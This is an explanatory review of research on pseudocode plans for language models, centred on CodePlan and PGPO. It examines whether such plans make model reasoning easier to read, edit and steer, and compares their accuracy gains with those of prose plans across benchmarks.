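# Are pseudocode plans easier to read and steer than a language model's free-text reasoning?

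## What are pseudocode plans, and what should legible and controllable mean?

A pseudocode plan is a short outline in code-like notation that a language model writes before it answers a question. It uses programming constructs such as functions, loops and if-statements to set out the order and logic of the work, but it doesn't have to run on a computer. The model then writes its response below the plan, usually in ordinary language.

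Wen, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models by Scaling Code-Form Planning*, trained models to work this way. The paper appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025 under the title *CodePlan*, which is also the name of the method. Most of the paper concerns accuracy, but it also claims that the method allows "the controllable generation of Y that adheres to the human-readable plan Z", where Y is the response and Z the plan. If that is right, a person could read the plan, correct a bad step and get a corrected answer. For that to work, people must be able to read the plans well enough to spot the bad step, and the response must keep to the plan.

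### How a plan affects what comes after it

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. To choose each token it takes in all the text so far: the question, the plan, and whatever part of the response already exists. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the process as a recurrence. If S₀ is the user's input and M is the model, then

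S₍ₖ₊₁₎ = S₍ₖ₎ ⊕ M(S₍ₖ₎)

where ⊕ means "append". Nothing passes from one step to the next except the text itself. They compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word. Any intermediate result that the person does not write down has to be worked out again.

A plan can matter a great deal, because changing the text in the model's context may change the words that follow. But the context also contains the original question. In Wen and colleagues' notation, the model generates the response from p(Y | X, Z), the probability of response Y given both the question X and the plan Z. A model that can answer from X alone may make little use of Z. Ordinary generation doesn't compare the response with the plan or block tokens that depart from it.

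Research on agents gives some idea of how far models stray from a plan in practice. An agent is a model that acts in steps, such as editing files or browsing websites, and reads the result of each step before choosing the next. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent. The standard instructions contained a plan in ordinary language: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it, validate the patch. The researchers call such a plan "only advisory and without enforcement". One model usually skipped the reproduction step, and another often left phases out or took them in the wrong order. But success fell when the researchers deleted the plan, and performance also suffered when they deleted a single phase, even one the agent usually skipped.

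Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, studied plans that models wrote for themselves. A rule-based checker passed a run only if every step it could match occurred in the declared order, with extra actions allowed in between. Between 12% and 68% of runs passed, depending on the model and the benchmark. Runs with longer plans passed less often. When DeepSeek-V4 browsed the web, it followed 39% of its plans with four or five steps and 6% of those with more than ten.

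These figures probably overstate the problem for a model that answers a maths question in one go. An agent discovers things as it acts, so some departures from its plan will be good judgement. Neither study used pseudocode, but both show that a model can have a plan in its context and not follow it.

### The same problem in four forms

Suppose someone has to send a parcel. It must arrive within three days and carry insurance, and the sender wants the lowest price.

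| Courier | Price | Days | Insured |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £4 | 5 | yes |
| B | £6 | 2 | no |
| C | £9 | 3 | yes |
| D | £12 | 1 | yes |

A **chain-of-thought** is free-text reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, with planning and detailed working mixed together:

> A is the cheapest at £4 but takes five days, so that's no good. B takes two days but has no insurance. C takes three days and has insurance, for £9. D would work too but costs £12. So it's C.

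The text contains all the facts and eliminations, and a reader can check each against the table. The method is harder to see because the text contains no explicit rule, so a reader has to infer one from the order in which couriers drop out.

A **prose plan** is a short outline in ordinary language, written before the detailed answer:

> Discard every courier that is too slow or offers no insurance. Choose the cheapest of the rest.

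The plan now states the method explicitly and leaves out the working. It would work for any list of couriers, and a person could approve it without looking at any prices. It doesn't cover the case where no courier qualifies, but adding a sentence would fix that.

A **pseudocode plan** expresses the same outline in code-like notation:

```
def choose_courier(couriers):
    suitable = []
    for c in couriers:
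        if arrives_in_time(c) and insured(c):
            suitable.append(c)
    if not suitable:
        return "no courier meets both conditions"
    return cheapest(suitable)
```

The layout makes explicit what the reader had to infer from the prose. Indentation shows which steps repeat for each courier, the word "and" joins the two conditions, and the price comparison comes after the loop. The empty case has its own branch. But `arrives_in_time`, `insured` and `cheapest` have no definitions, so a computer would stop with an error. The model has to supply their meaning when it writes the response, and it can still get the comparison wrong.

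An **executable program** is code complete enough for an interpreter to run and return a result:

```
couriers = [("A", 4, 5, True), ("B", 6, 2, False),
            ("C", 9, 3, True), ("D", 12, 1, True)]
suitable = [c for c in couriers if c[2] <= 3 and c[3]]
print(min(suitable, key=lambda c: c[1])[0] if suitable else "none")
```

The interpreter prints C. If someone changes `<= 3` to `< 3`, it prints D every time. Once the program exists, its output no longer depends on a model following it. But a reader must know that `c[2]` stands for days and `c[1]` for price.

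Researchers differ in how strictly they define pseudocode. *PGPO* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a fairly strict format for agents' plans. Each step has an identifier and a name, with optional parameters, return values and control flow, and the plan also lists the particular objects the task involves. Wen and colleagues ask only for high-level "pseudo Python code" of under 200 words. They say they don't require code that runs because a sketch of the logic is enough for their purposes, pseudocode takes fewer tokens, and models in a pilot study struggled to write fully executable plans across varied tasks.

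Some of their published plans are close to being programs. One, for a puzzle about multiples of 7, is valid Python and would return the correct answer, 28, if run. Another, for a question about the founding of New Zealand, is not valid Python but already contains the date that the response then gives. The practical difference between a pseudocode plan and a program is therefore often whether a model or an interpreter produces the answer.

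Wen and colleagues also compare the forms in a table, where they mark chain-of-thought, prose plans and pseudocode plans all as interpretable. They distinguish pseudocode from the other two by its "structuring", meaning its ability to represent complex logic. So their phrase "human-readable" is not a claim that pseudocode is easier to read than prose, which would need separate evidence.

### Legibility, controllability and faithfulness

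Legibility is how well a reader can follow a text, predict what comes next and find mistakes in it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) rightly notes that earlier work defines the term inconsistently. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes legible reasoning as "clear and easy to check". *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) counts reasoning as legible if a person can read and follow the text. A confused argument can be fully legible by that definition, even if it has no bearing on the final answer.

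The difference between following a plan and checking it matters for pseudocode, because readers can easily follow a tidy plan and miss a mistake in it. In one example from Wen and colleagues, a user asks how many times the words "Amazon", "river" and "you" appear in a passage. The model's plan splits the passage into sentences and, for each word, adds one for every sentence that contains it. Wen and colleagues describe this plan as correct, but it counts sentences rather than appearances, so it undercounts "Amazon", which appears twice in the first sentence.

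Controllability is how reliably a chosen change to the plan produces the matching change in the response. The word "matching" is important. If a person replaces `cheapest` with `fastest` in the courier plan, the answer should move from C to D. A move to B would show that the plan has some influence, but the person would not have got what the edit called for. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, describe the hope behind structured reasoning in similar terms: practitioners expect to inspect, edit and override a checklist or rubric in order to steer the result. (The paper *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* uses "controllability" for a model's own ability to shape its reasoning on request, which is a different matter.)

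Faithfulness is the degree to which the answer depends on the written reasoning, rather than merely agreeing with it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when information passes from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer, and unfaithful when it passes directly from prompt to answer, though the reasoning may still look plausible. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose checking a single step by replacing it with its negation and seeing whether the answer stays the same. If a model still picks C after "C has insurance" becomes "C has no insurance", the answer did not depend on that step. They also require a faithful explanation to disclose every critical cause of the answer. They would like its reasoning to be sound, but do not strictly require this, since the model's own reasoning may be wrong.

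Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found evidence of the shortcut in *Reasoning Theater*. They trained probes to read a model's final answer from its internal activity while it was still reasoning. On easy recall questions, the probes could do this long before a monitor could predict the answer from the text. The gap was smaller on hard, multi-step questions, where the models seemed to need the reasoning. A courier problem with four rows is probably closer to the easy questions, so a current model could settle on C almost immediately and then write a plan that leads to it.

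A plan can have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose the model wrote the pseudocode plan above and then answered "Courier B, at £6". The plan would be just as legible, but the model would have ignored it. The word-counting case is close to this. After writing its plan, the model gave three totals without showing any of the counting. Wen and colleagues class this as a failure to follow the plan.

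Levy and colleagues imagine the reverse case, a process that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, ...), a sequence in which each term depends on all the earlier ones. The process adds 10 to every number before writing it down and subtracts 10 when it reads the number back. It writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and then reports 42. An outsider could make little of this text, yet the written numbers fully determine the answer. If someone changes the 12 to 13 before the process continues, it will write 17, 30 and 73, and report 63. The text is faithful in the sense that the answer depends on it. It is also controllable, but only by someone who knows about the added 10.

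Controllability and faithfulness are harder to separate, because an edit cannot steer an answer that does not depend on the text at all, but they still differ. A model might reach C directly from the table, write a plan that agrees, and still follow the plan when a person edits it to ask for the fastest courier. The edit would work even though the original plan had not produced the original answer. An answer might also depend on the plan but change so unpredictably when a person edits the plan that they have no useful control over it.

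Reasoning text that is easier for people to follow can also be less useful for training a model. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to rate four kinds of reasoning text, with 25 people for each kind. Raw reasoning from the model DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.46 out of 5 for being easy to follow step by step, against 4.84 for short texts generated by an algorithm. But training on the raw reasoning gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models they tried. A gain in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the text is easy to read. Nobody edited the texts, so the study did not test steering.

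### What the claim needs

Wen and colleagues say that a model writing out an if-statement is "explicitly conditioned" on the branches in the code, "ensuring adherence to the intended logic". Conditioning does not ensure adherence, for the reasons above, and their own error analysis includes a response that departed from its plan. Their main result is a 25.1% average relative improvement in accuracy across 13 benchmarks over models trained to answer directly. They ran no experiments in which people read the plans, or in which a plan was changed to see what happened to the answer.

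Readability and control need different tests. To test readability, a researcher can show people plans and measure how well they predict the next step or find a planted mistake, without running a model. To test control, the researcher must edit the plan while keeping the question the same, then check whether the answer changes to the one the edited plan implies. It also matters that the person and the model work from the same text. Roytburg and colleagues left several commercial models out of their study because the companies' interfaces provide only summaries of the reasoning, and correcting a summary would not change the reasoning behind it.

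## How does a model learn to plan in pseudocode?

People rarely write a plan in code before answering a question in prose, so a model has few existing examples to learn from. Wen and colleagues made their own by collecting finished answers and having another model write a plan for each one.

The researchers started from WebInstruct, a large collection of prompts and responses that others had built automatically from web pages. For each pair, they prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, to describe the logic of the response in pseudo-Python. They asked for short, high-level code from which a model could "easily generate the response", and they discarded plans that had no valid ending. The final dataset has 2,335,072 triples of prompt, plan and response, and the average plan is about a third as long as the response.

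They also tried a stricter filter that checked whether each plan made its response easier to predict, but dropped it because it improved the trained models only marginally in a pilot study. Some plans in the dataset may therefore carry little information about the response that follows.

Finally, they trained Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2 on the triples. A single model learns both to write the plan from the prompt and to write the response from the prompt and the plan.

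Two of the published training examples show what the annotator produced. In one, the task is to find which of 4, 7, 31, 117 and 324 are prime. The response rules out 4 and 324 because they are even, and 117 because it equals 3 × 39. The plan would give the right answer by a different method, dividing each number by every integer from 2 up to its square root. In the other example, the task is to find the tenth prime above 50. The plan starts searching at 53, the first prime listed in the response. Someone who hadn't seen the response would probably have started at 51.

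### The training objective

Let p(Y | X) be the probability that a model assigns to response Y after prompt X. Ordinary training makes the responses in the dataset more probable by minimising the log-loss, −log p(Y | X). This loss is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls.

Now suppose the model writes a plan first. It could write many different plans, and it might reach Y from any of them. The probability of writing a particular plan Z and then Y is p(Z | X) × p(Y | X, Z). Adding this up over all plans gives

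p(Y | X) = Σ p(Z | X) p(Y | X, Z)

Nobody can compute this sum, because it runs over every text that could serve as a plan. But no item in it is negative, so a single item can't be larger than the total. For any one plan Z*, then,

p(Y | X) ≥ p(Z* | X) p(Y | X, Z*)

Taking negative logs reverses the inequality and turns the product into a sum:

−log p(Y | X) ≤ −log p(Z* | X) − log p(Y | X, Z*)

Wen and colleagues minimise the right-hand side, with the annotator's plan as Z*. This pushes down a ceiling on the log-loss they would have liked to minimise directly. (Their own derivation is more general. It starts from a probability distribution over plans and then puts all the probability on one plan from an imagined "gold annotator".)

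The plan term, −log p(Z* | X), falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the annotated plan given only the question. The response term, −log p(Y | X, Z*), falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the response given both the question and that plan.

The choice of Z* can greatly affect the training loss. Suppose a model can write only two plans for the courier problem. It writes plan A with probability 0.6 and then gives the desired response with probability 0.5. It writes plan B with probability 0.4 and then gives the desired response with probability 0.1. The total probability of the response is 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.34, a log-loss of 1.08 in natural logs. If the annotator supplies plan A, the training loss is 0.51 + 0.69 = 1.20, which is close to 1.08. If the annotator supplies plan B, the loss is 0.92 + 2.30 = 3.22, and training teaches the model to write a plan that doesn't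 help much.

The two terms also trade off against each other. An empty plan takes no effort to write but leaves the response as hard as before. A plan that copies out the whole response reduces the response term almost to zero but moves all the difficulty into the plan. Wen and colleagues conclude that a good plan must be both informative and concise, so their annotation instructions ask for a balance. When they measured the two terms, pseudocode plans had a lower total than prose plans.

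This loss does not measure whether the response follows the plan. The model can lower the response term by drawing on either Z* or X. The training data also does little to train the model to favor the plan when the two conflict, because the annotator derived each plan from a response to the same question. Editing a plan creates this kind of conflict, and Wen and colleagues did not include edited plans in the training data.

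### Planning without the answer

The annotator reads the question and the finished response, then summarises the response as a plan. The trained model has only the question and must write the plan before any response exists.

The model's job is harder than the annotator's, and the model sometimes gets the plan wrong. In one published failure, the model is told that 1 February 2008 is a Friday and asked for the date of the last Friday of that month. Its plan handles the leap year correctly, with one branch for 29 days and another for 28. The plan then subtracts the remainder of 29 ÷ 7 from 29, which gives 28. But the Fridays fall on the 1st, 8th, 15th, 22nd and 29th, so the answer should be 29. The model repeats the plan's formula in its response and answers 28.

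Reading a plan could be useful in a case like this. The mistake is on one line, and Wen and colleagues point out that subtracting 1 before taking the remainder would fix it.

Hindsight also affects what the model learns to put in a plan. An annotator that has seen the answer can include parts of it, like the 53 in the prime-number plan. A model that imitates such plans may learn to state facts before showing any working. The New Zealand plan, which already contained the founding date, may be an example. It is unclear whether such a plan records how the model found its answer.

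### Why code?

Wen and colleagues discuss using learned vectors as hidden plans, which might capture subtler information than written ones. They chose written plans because these are simpler and easier to explain, and because hidden plans add computation and can suffer from "posterior collapse", where the model learns to ignore them.

Wen and colleagues argue for writing plans in code mainly because of what its constructs can express. An if-statement lets the reasoning depend on an earlier result, and a loop applies the same operation to each item. Functions name pieces of work that the plan can reuse, and they let a large task contain smaller ones. The two prime-number plans, for instance, share a function called `is_prime`. Wen and colleagues think this kind of reuse helps explain why their method learns more from the same amount of data.

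They also argue that code is easier for a model to write because pretraining data contains far more code than prose plans. A reader who doesn't program could still find a plan written in code harder to follow.

One plan in *CodePlan* answers the question of how many digits a printer needs to number the pages of a 240-page book. Shortened, and with clearer names, it looks like this:

```
def digits_on(page):
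    if page <= 9: return 1
    elif page <= 99: return 2
    else: return 3

total = 0
for page in range(1, 241):
    total = total + digits_on(page)
```

The response keeps the plan's three branches but not its loop. It counts 9 pages with one-digit numbers, 90 with two-digit numbers and 141 with three-digit numbers, then adds 9 + 180 + 423 to get 612. This is correct and quicker than going through all 240 pages, so a response can follow its plan loosely without anything having gone wrong.

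Code is a less obvious fit for essay questions. Asked to compare renewable energy sources, the model wrote a plan that scored each source numerically. Solar power got 0.8 for feasibility and geothermal got 0.4, and a function labelled scores below 0.5 "not feasible". The model appears to have made these numbers up. In the published extract of its response, it calls solar power "highly feasible" but describes geothermal energy as reliable, though expensive and dependent on local geology. The scores make the plan look precise, but they have little to do with how the model wrote the essay.

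An interpreter would not have helped with that question. Wen and colleagues cite generality, length and the difficulty of writing working code for every task as reasons for not requiring plans to run. These reasons make the most sense for open-ended prompts like this one.

### How good must the annotator be?

Wen and colleagues repeated the training with plans from a smaller and a larger annotator. The scores below are averages over maths benchmarks and over benchmarks whose questions require facts from several passages.

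| Source of the training plans | Maths | Multi-passage questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 45.1 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 51.7 | 38.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 50.8 | 37.7 |
| No plans | 46.9 | 33.4 |

The last row averages scores they report elsewhere for Mistral-7B trained on the same data without plans, and is not part of their comparison. The Llama-3-8B row exactly matches their main results for Mistral-7B.

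They conclude that a competent annotator is enough, and that further improvements in plan quality make little difference. The small gap between the 8B and 70B annotators supports this, at least for these two kinds of task. But the model trained on Gemma-2B's plans did worse than the one trained without plans. Bad plans seem to do harm, which is some evidence that the plans affect the response.

These scores measure only the trained model's accuracy, so the 70B model's plans may have been clearer to people without raising the score. They may also have been better but harder for a 7B model to reproduce.

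Wen and colleagues report that planning adds little time and no memory use at inference, when the trained model answers questions. Average time per example rose from 0.055 to 0.058 seconds on one A100 graphics processor, or about 5%, and memory use stayed at 30 GB. Such a small increase in time is hard to reconcile with plans a third as long as the responses, because a model takes time to write every token. A model of this size could also write only a handful of tokens in 0.055 seconds on that hardware. The figures may be times per token, in which case planning would increase the time per example by well over 5%.

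### Plans for agents

Cao and colleagues train agents to do household tasks, shop online and craft Minecraft items in text-based simulations. In each round, their agent writes a thought, takes an action and reads an observation from the environment. With their method, PGPO (Planning Guided Preference Optimization), the agent begins its first thought with a pseudocode plan.

The plan for heating an apple and putting it on a dining table starts with this step:

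`Step 1. object_name, location = locate_object(candidate_locations)`

"Step 1" is the identifier and `locate_object` is the name. The parameter in brackets holds the places to search, and the return values on the left stand for what the agent will learn by searching. A step includes control flow, such as `if` or `for`, only when the plan doesn't simply run in order. A separate list of entities identifies the object in this example as an apple and the candidate locations as the fridge and cabinets. With a different list, the same steps would work for heating a potato. Cao and colleagues expect that separating the steps from the entities will help agents with unfamiliar tasks.

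They obtained their training plans in hindsight too, from records of experts completing the tasks. They extracted the thoughts from each record and had GPT-4o summarise them as a prose plan, then convert that into pseudocode. They told GPT-4o to leave out information from the observations, which the agent would not have when it planned. Some of this information could still get in, since the thoughts often refer to what the agent has just found. Three researchers then checked the plans' format and their consistency with the records, and corrected about 15% of the plans. Checking by hand was practical because the dataset was small, with 4,848 records compared with CodePlan's 2.3 million triples.

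The first stage of training resembles CodePlan's. The agent learns to write a plan given the task, then to write each thought and action given the task, the plan and everything that has happened so far.

The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of texts where one is better than the other. If w is the better text, l the worse one, π the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy of it from before this stage, the loss is

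−log σ(β [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of w more than that of l, with both measured relative to the frozen copy.

Cao and colleagues build two sets of pairs. For their "plan-driven reward," the agent writes its own plan and attempts the whole task. They compare its score with that of the expert's record and use the plan and actions from whichever scored higher as the better text in the pair.

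The plan-following reward compares single rounds. The agent receives the expert's plan and first round, then produces its own second round. The researchers then let the agent finish the task from there five times and average the results. If four of the five attempts succeed, the second round scores 0.8. They score the expert's second round the same way and prefer whichever round scores higher.

Despite its name, this reward does not compare the agent's action with the plan. Cao and colleagues assume that actions that follow a good plan will tend to succeed. This is a reasonable way to raise scores, and removing this part of the training lowered results by 1.5 to 2.1 points. But an agent that ignored the plan and found a better route would receive full reward. Training an agent to follow edited plans would require rewarding agreement with the plan directly, even when the plan is not the best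 way to finish the task.

The full loss combines the two preference losses with an ordinary log-loss on the better plans and actions, because DPO alone can make even the preferred text less probable. The researchers repeat the process for up to four rounds, starting each one from the improved agent. They also tried rewarding every step, but this made performance worse. When they checked the resulting data by hand, they found that in some pairs it might be unclear which text was better.

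### Rewards for useful plans

More recent work offers other ways to train models to plan, though mostly in other notations. In *PseudoAct*, Yihan Wen and Chen (2026) do use pseudocode for agents, with seven constructs that include loops, branches and fallbacks for failed steps, but they rely on the coding ability that models already have from pretraining. Models have improved a great deal since CodePlan's Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that they struggled to write executable plans, so they may now need less special training just to write a plan in the right format.

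*Plan Then Action* (2025) uses a method close to CodePlan's. A larger model summarises each question and its worked reasoning as a plan, and the smaller model learns to write the plan before the reasoning. Reinforcement learning then rewards plan quality. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to PGPO. It runs an agent several times on each plan, ranks the plans by results and uses the rankings for DPO.

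Training can also reward a model when its later reasoning agrees with its plan. In *Plan Before Search* (2026), a search agent divides a question into sub-questions, and part of its reward depends on how many words each sub-question shares with the agent's thinking on it. The reward stops rising once the overlap passes a threshold, so the agent gains nothing by copying the plan word for word. This comes nearer to rewarding plan-following than PGPO does, but shared words are weak evidence that the agent followed its plan, because it could repeat every word of "which courier is cheapest?" and then pick the fastest courier.

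Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, reward reasoning for the difference it makes. One model, the planner, writes the reasoning. A second model, the executor, uses it to produce the answer and does not change during training. The reward is

0.5 × success + 0.5 × quality × uplift

Success is whether the answer is correct. Quality is a score between 0 and 1, given by a model trained to judge the reasoning, partly on examples with planted errors such as missed edge cases and premature answers. Uplift is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it. If the executor solves a problem in one of four attempts without the reasoning and three of four with it, the uplift is 0.5. With a quality score of 0.8 and a correct answer, the reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7. If the executor always solves the problem with or without the reasoning,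 the uplift is zero and the reward for a correct answer is 0.5, however good the reasoning is.

On coding tasks, this reward gave average scores 2.0 to 2.6 points higher than rewarding success alone. The reasoning was ordinary tagged text, but a researcher could apply the same reward to pseudocode plans. It would favour plans that the executor uses, which CodePlan's loss doesn't guarantee, but it wouldn't teach the executor to respond correctly to an edited plan. For that, the training data would need to pair one question with several plans, each followed by the answer that plan calls for.

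## Do pseudocode plans improve answers more than prose plans?

Models trained to write plans have so far answered better with pseudocode than with prose, though often by only a few points. Simply asking a model to reason in code instead of prose makes almost no difference. All of these results measure accuracy, so they provide little evidence of whether responses follow the plans.

### CodePlan's results

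Wen and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B on 13 benchmarks covering mathematics, symbolic puzzles, instruction-following, questions that combine facts from several passages, and household tasks in a text-based simulation. They trained each model on the same web data with and without pseudocode plans. They also instructed every model to write a chain-of-thought, so the comparison is between reasoning with a plan and reasoning without one.

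They also tested the original models, both as they were and with a prompt asking for a prose plan first. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

| Model and benchmark | Original model | Prompted prose plan | Trained without plans | CodePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K (school maths) | 46.9 | 45.5 | 54.1 | 59.5 |
| Mistral-7B, joining last letters | 39.5 | 41.5 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA (two passages) | 35.4 | 35.8 | 33.0 | 40.4 |
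| Mistral-7B, household tasks | 23.2 | 25.2 | 14.1 | 23.2 |
| Llama-2-13B, GSM8K | 30.2 | 22.0 | 44.3 | 49.5 |
| Llama-2-13B, tracking coin flips | 85.5 | 81.5 | 59.7 | 100.0 |

The headline gain of 25.1% is an average of relative improvements over training without plans. On GSM8K, Mistral rose 5.4 points, from 54.1% to 59.5%, which is a relative gain of 10%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a model's answer beats GPT-4's, Mistral rose fewer points, from 6.0% to 10.7%, but the relative gain was 78%. A few results like this raise the average, and the median gain in the main results is about 16%.

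Some of the gains also make up for damage done by the training data. Training without plans cut Llama-2-13B's coin-flip score from 85.5% to 59.7%, so CodePlan's perfect score is 40 points above the trained model but only 14.5 above the original. On household tasks, Mistral with CodePlan matched the original model, and the prompted prose plans did slightly better. That benchmark has about 100 tasks, so a two-point lead is a difference of about two tasks.

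Wen and colleagues also report that plans help more on harder questions. On MuSiQue, where questions need two, three or four linked facts, CodePlan's relative gain over training without plans was 6.3% on the two-fact questions and 43.8% on the four-fact ones. A plan plausibly matters more when there is more to organise, but each group had only 200 questions, and relative gains look larger when the starting score is low. The comparison did not include prose plans, which might show the same pattern.

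### The same training with prose plans

The prompted prose plans in the table are a weak baseline for CodePlan, because those models had no training in planning. The prompt lowered the GSM8K scores of all three models. With Mistral, CodePlan scores 14 points higher than the prose-plan prompt, but training on the web data without any plans accounts for 8.6 of those points.

Wen and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test by replacing the pseudocode in the training data with prose plans. They used the same annotator and almost the same instructions. Prose plans gave a moderate improvement over no plans, and pseudocode gave a larger one. Its relative lead over prose was 4% in mathematics, 27.2% in symbolic reasoning, 6.5% in instruction-following and 27.5% in household tasks. Wen and colleagues give no figure for the multi-passage questions, where the gap was smaller.

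In mathematics, pseudocode plans beat prose plans by one or two points on each of the three models. CodePlan's total gain over training without plans was three to six points, so more than half of it seems to come from having a plan, in either notation. The 27.5% lead in household tasks is a difference of only three to seven tasks, depending on the model.

The result for symbolic puzzles is more convincing, since those benchmarks contain 2,500 questions in total. Many of the puzzles can also be solved with a short loop. In one, the model has to join the last letters of "Ofe Aliza Betzy Rohan". CodePlan's plan loops over the words and adds each final letter to a variable called `concatenated_result`. The response then builds up the answer in the same way, from e to ea, eay and finally eayn. The model trained without plans went wrong at the third word and answered "eaeya". A prose plan could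 also include an instruction to go through the words in order, but the loop names the variable that the model has to keep updating.

### The same comparison for agents

Cao and colleagues compared prose and pseudocode plans before they added any of PGPO's rewards. They trained four models on three versions of expert records, which began with no plan, a prose plan or a pseudocode plan. In all three versions, the agents wrote a thought before each action. They were tested on household tasks similar to those in training, household tasks in unfamiliar rooms, and online shopping.

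Pseudocode scored highest in 10 of these 12 comparisons, including those for all four models in unfamiliar rooms. Prose scored highest in the other two, both on the familiar household tasks.

GPT-4o had written the training plans, so the agents might have been learning from a stronger model. Cao and colleagues checked this by repeating the experiment with plans that Mistral-7B wrote itself. The average rewards, out of 100, were:

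| Training data | Familiar household tasks | Unfamiliar rooms | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 72.1 | 68.7 | 61.8 |
| Prose plan | 70.7 | 69.4 | 63.0 |
| Pseudocode plan | 75.0 | 72.4 | 63.6 |

Pseudocode still beats prose, but by only six household tasks out of 140 in the first column and four out of 134 in the second. The consistent pattern in unfamiliar rooms is better evidence than any single gap.

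With the full PGPO method, Llama-2-7B averaged 67.1 across the household, shopping and Minecraft tasks, compared with 62.6 with the best rival training method. When Cao and colleagues kept the method but switched to prose plans, scores fell by 0.7 points on familiar household tasks, 5.3 on household tasks in unfamiliar rooms, 2.6 on shopping and 3.0 on Minecraft. They think prose plans tie the agent too closely to the details of its training tasks. Agents with pseudocode plans also needed slightly fewer rounds to finish household tasks.

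However, their pseudocode plans can contain information that the prose plans lack. The pseudocode plan for heating an apple lists the fridge and cabinets as places to look, while the prose version just begins "look for the apple in the environment". An agent that has learned to list likely places has an advantage that doesn't depend on writing the plan as code.

A cleaner experiment would put the same information in both plans, so that any difference in the answers would be more likely to come from the format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) uses this kind of control for JSON and XML, two formats for structured data. It includes both prompts that demand a structured answer and a prose prompt that asks for the same content at a similar level of detail.

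### Reasoning in code without running it

Models often do better on calculation problems when they write a program and a computer runs it. But comparing this with ordinary reasoning changes two things at once: the notation and whatever carries out the steps. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, separated them by adding a condition in between:

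- **Prose reasoning:** the model reasons in words, with code forbidden, and gives an answer.
- **Simulated code:** the model writes a Python function, works through it in words and gives an answer.
- **Executed code:** Python runs the function that the model wrote for the simulated condition.

A model produces the answer in the first two conditions, so the difference between them shows the effect of notation. The difference between simulated and executed code shows the effect of running the program, since both conditions use the same one.

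The researchers gave six models 1,113 problems from 40 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic, sorting and finding short routes, and ran each problem three times. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Tasks | Prose reasoning | Simulated code | Executed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 17.21 | 17.37 | 48.84 |
| 3 arithmetic tasks | 46.2 | 47.3 | 86.2 |
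| 16 tasks whose work grows with the square of the input | 10.3 | 10.5 | 38.9 |
| 6 NP-hard tasks, with no known fast method | 17.6 | 16.8 | 69.7 |

Switching from prose to code raised accuracy by 0.15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.61, so an advantage of even one point is unlikely on these problems. Running the code added another 31.47 points.

The models often wrote a correct program and then failed to carry it out. In 33.08% of cases, the program returned the right answer while the model simulating it gave a wrong one. The reverse happened in 1.61% of cases. When the program was correct, the model's own answer was wrong about two-thirds of the time. A model could also fail to carry out a correct pseudocode plan.

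Tong and colleagues offer a simple model of why notation might not matter. Suppose a piece of reasoning consists of a core b, which determines the answer, and surface details u, such as the choice of words, which do not. A linear predictor guesses a·b + v·u, where a and v are its weights. If the surface details are just noise, the expected squared error is

R(a) + vᵀΣv

R(a) depends on how well the predictor uses the core, and Σ measures how much the surface details vary. The researchers assume that prose has all the variation of code and some extra. The second term is then at least as large for prose, so the same predictor can't do worse with code than with prose. A predictor that ignores the surface details (v = 0) does equally well with both.

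This argument depends on the assumption that code and prose contain the same essential reasoning, whereas Wen and colleagues think that code expresses some logic more precisely. Tong and colleagues tested the assumption by translating models' code into prose and giving the models that prose as reasoning. Overall, they found no significant difference in performance between the translations and reasoning originally written in prose. Claude Haiku 4.5, though, scored somewhat lower with the translations (52.0%) than with the original prose reasoning (56.5%). It scored 39.0% with the question alone.

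An earlier study with a similar design, *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), supports this. Models wrote a formal plan for maths and logic problems, either as a Python program or as a set of logical statements. For many models and datasets, answering straight after the plan gave only a small part of the benefit of written reasoning. The models did better when they worked through the plan step by step, and usually better still when a solver ran it.

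### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is that Wen and colleagues and Cao and colleagues trained their models to plan, while Tong and colleagues only gave instructions. A model may need training before its plans are worth following. In *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, St Sauver (2026) found that prose plans written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the GSM8K score of a smaller model, LLaDA-8B, from 75.6% to 87.2%. Plans that LLaDA wrote for itself, without special training, made no measurable difference.

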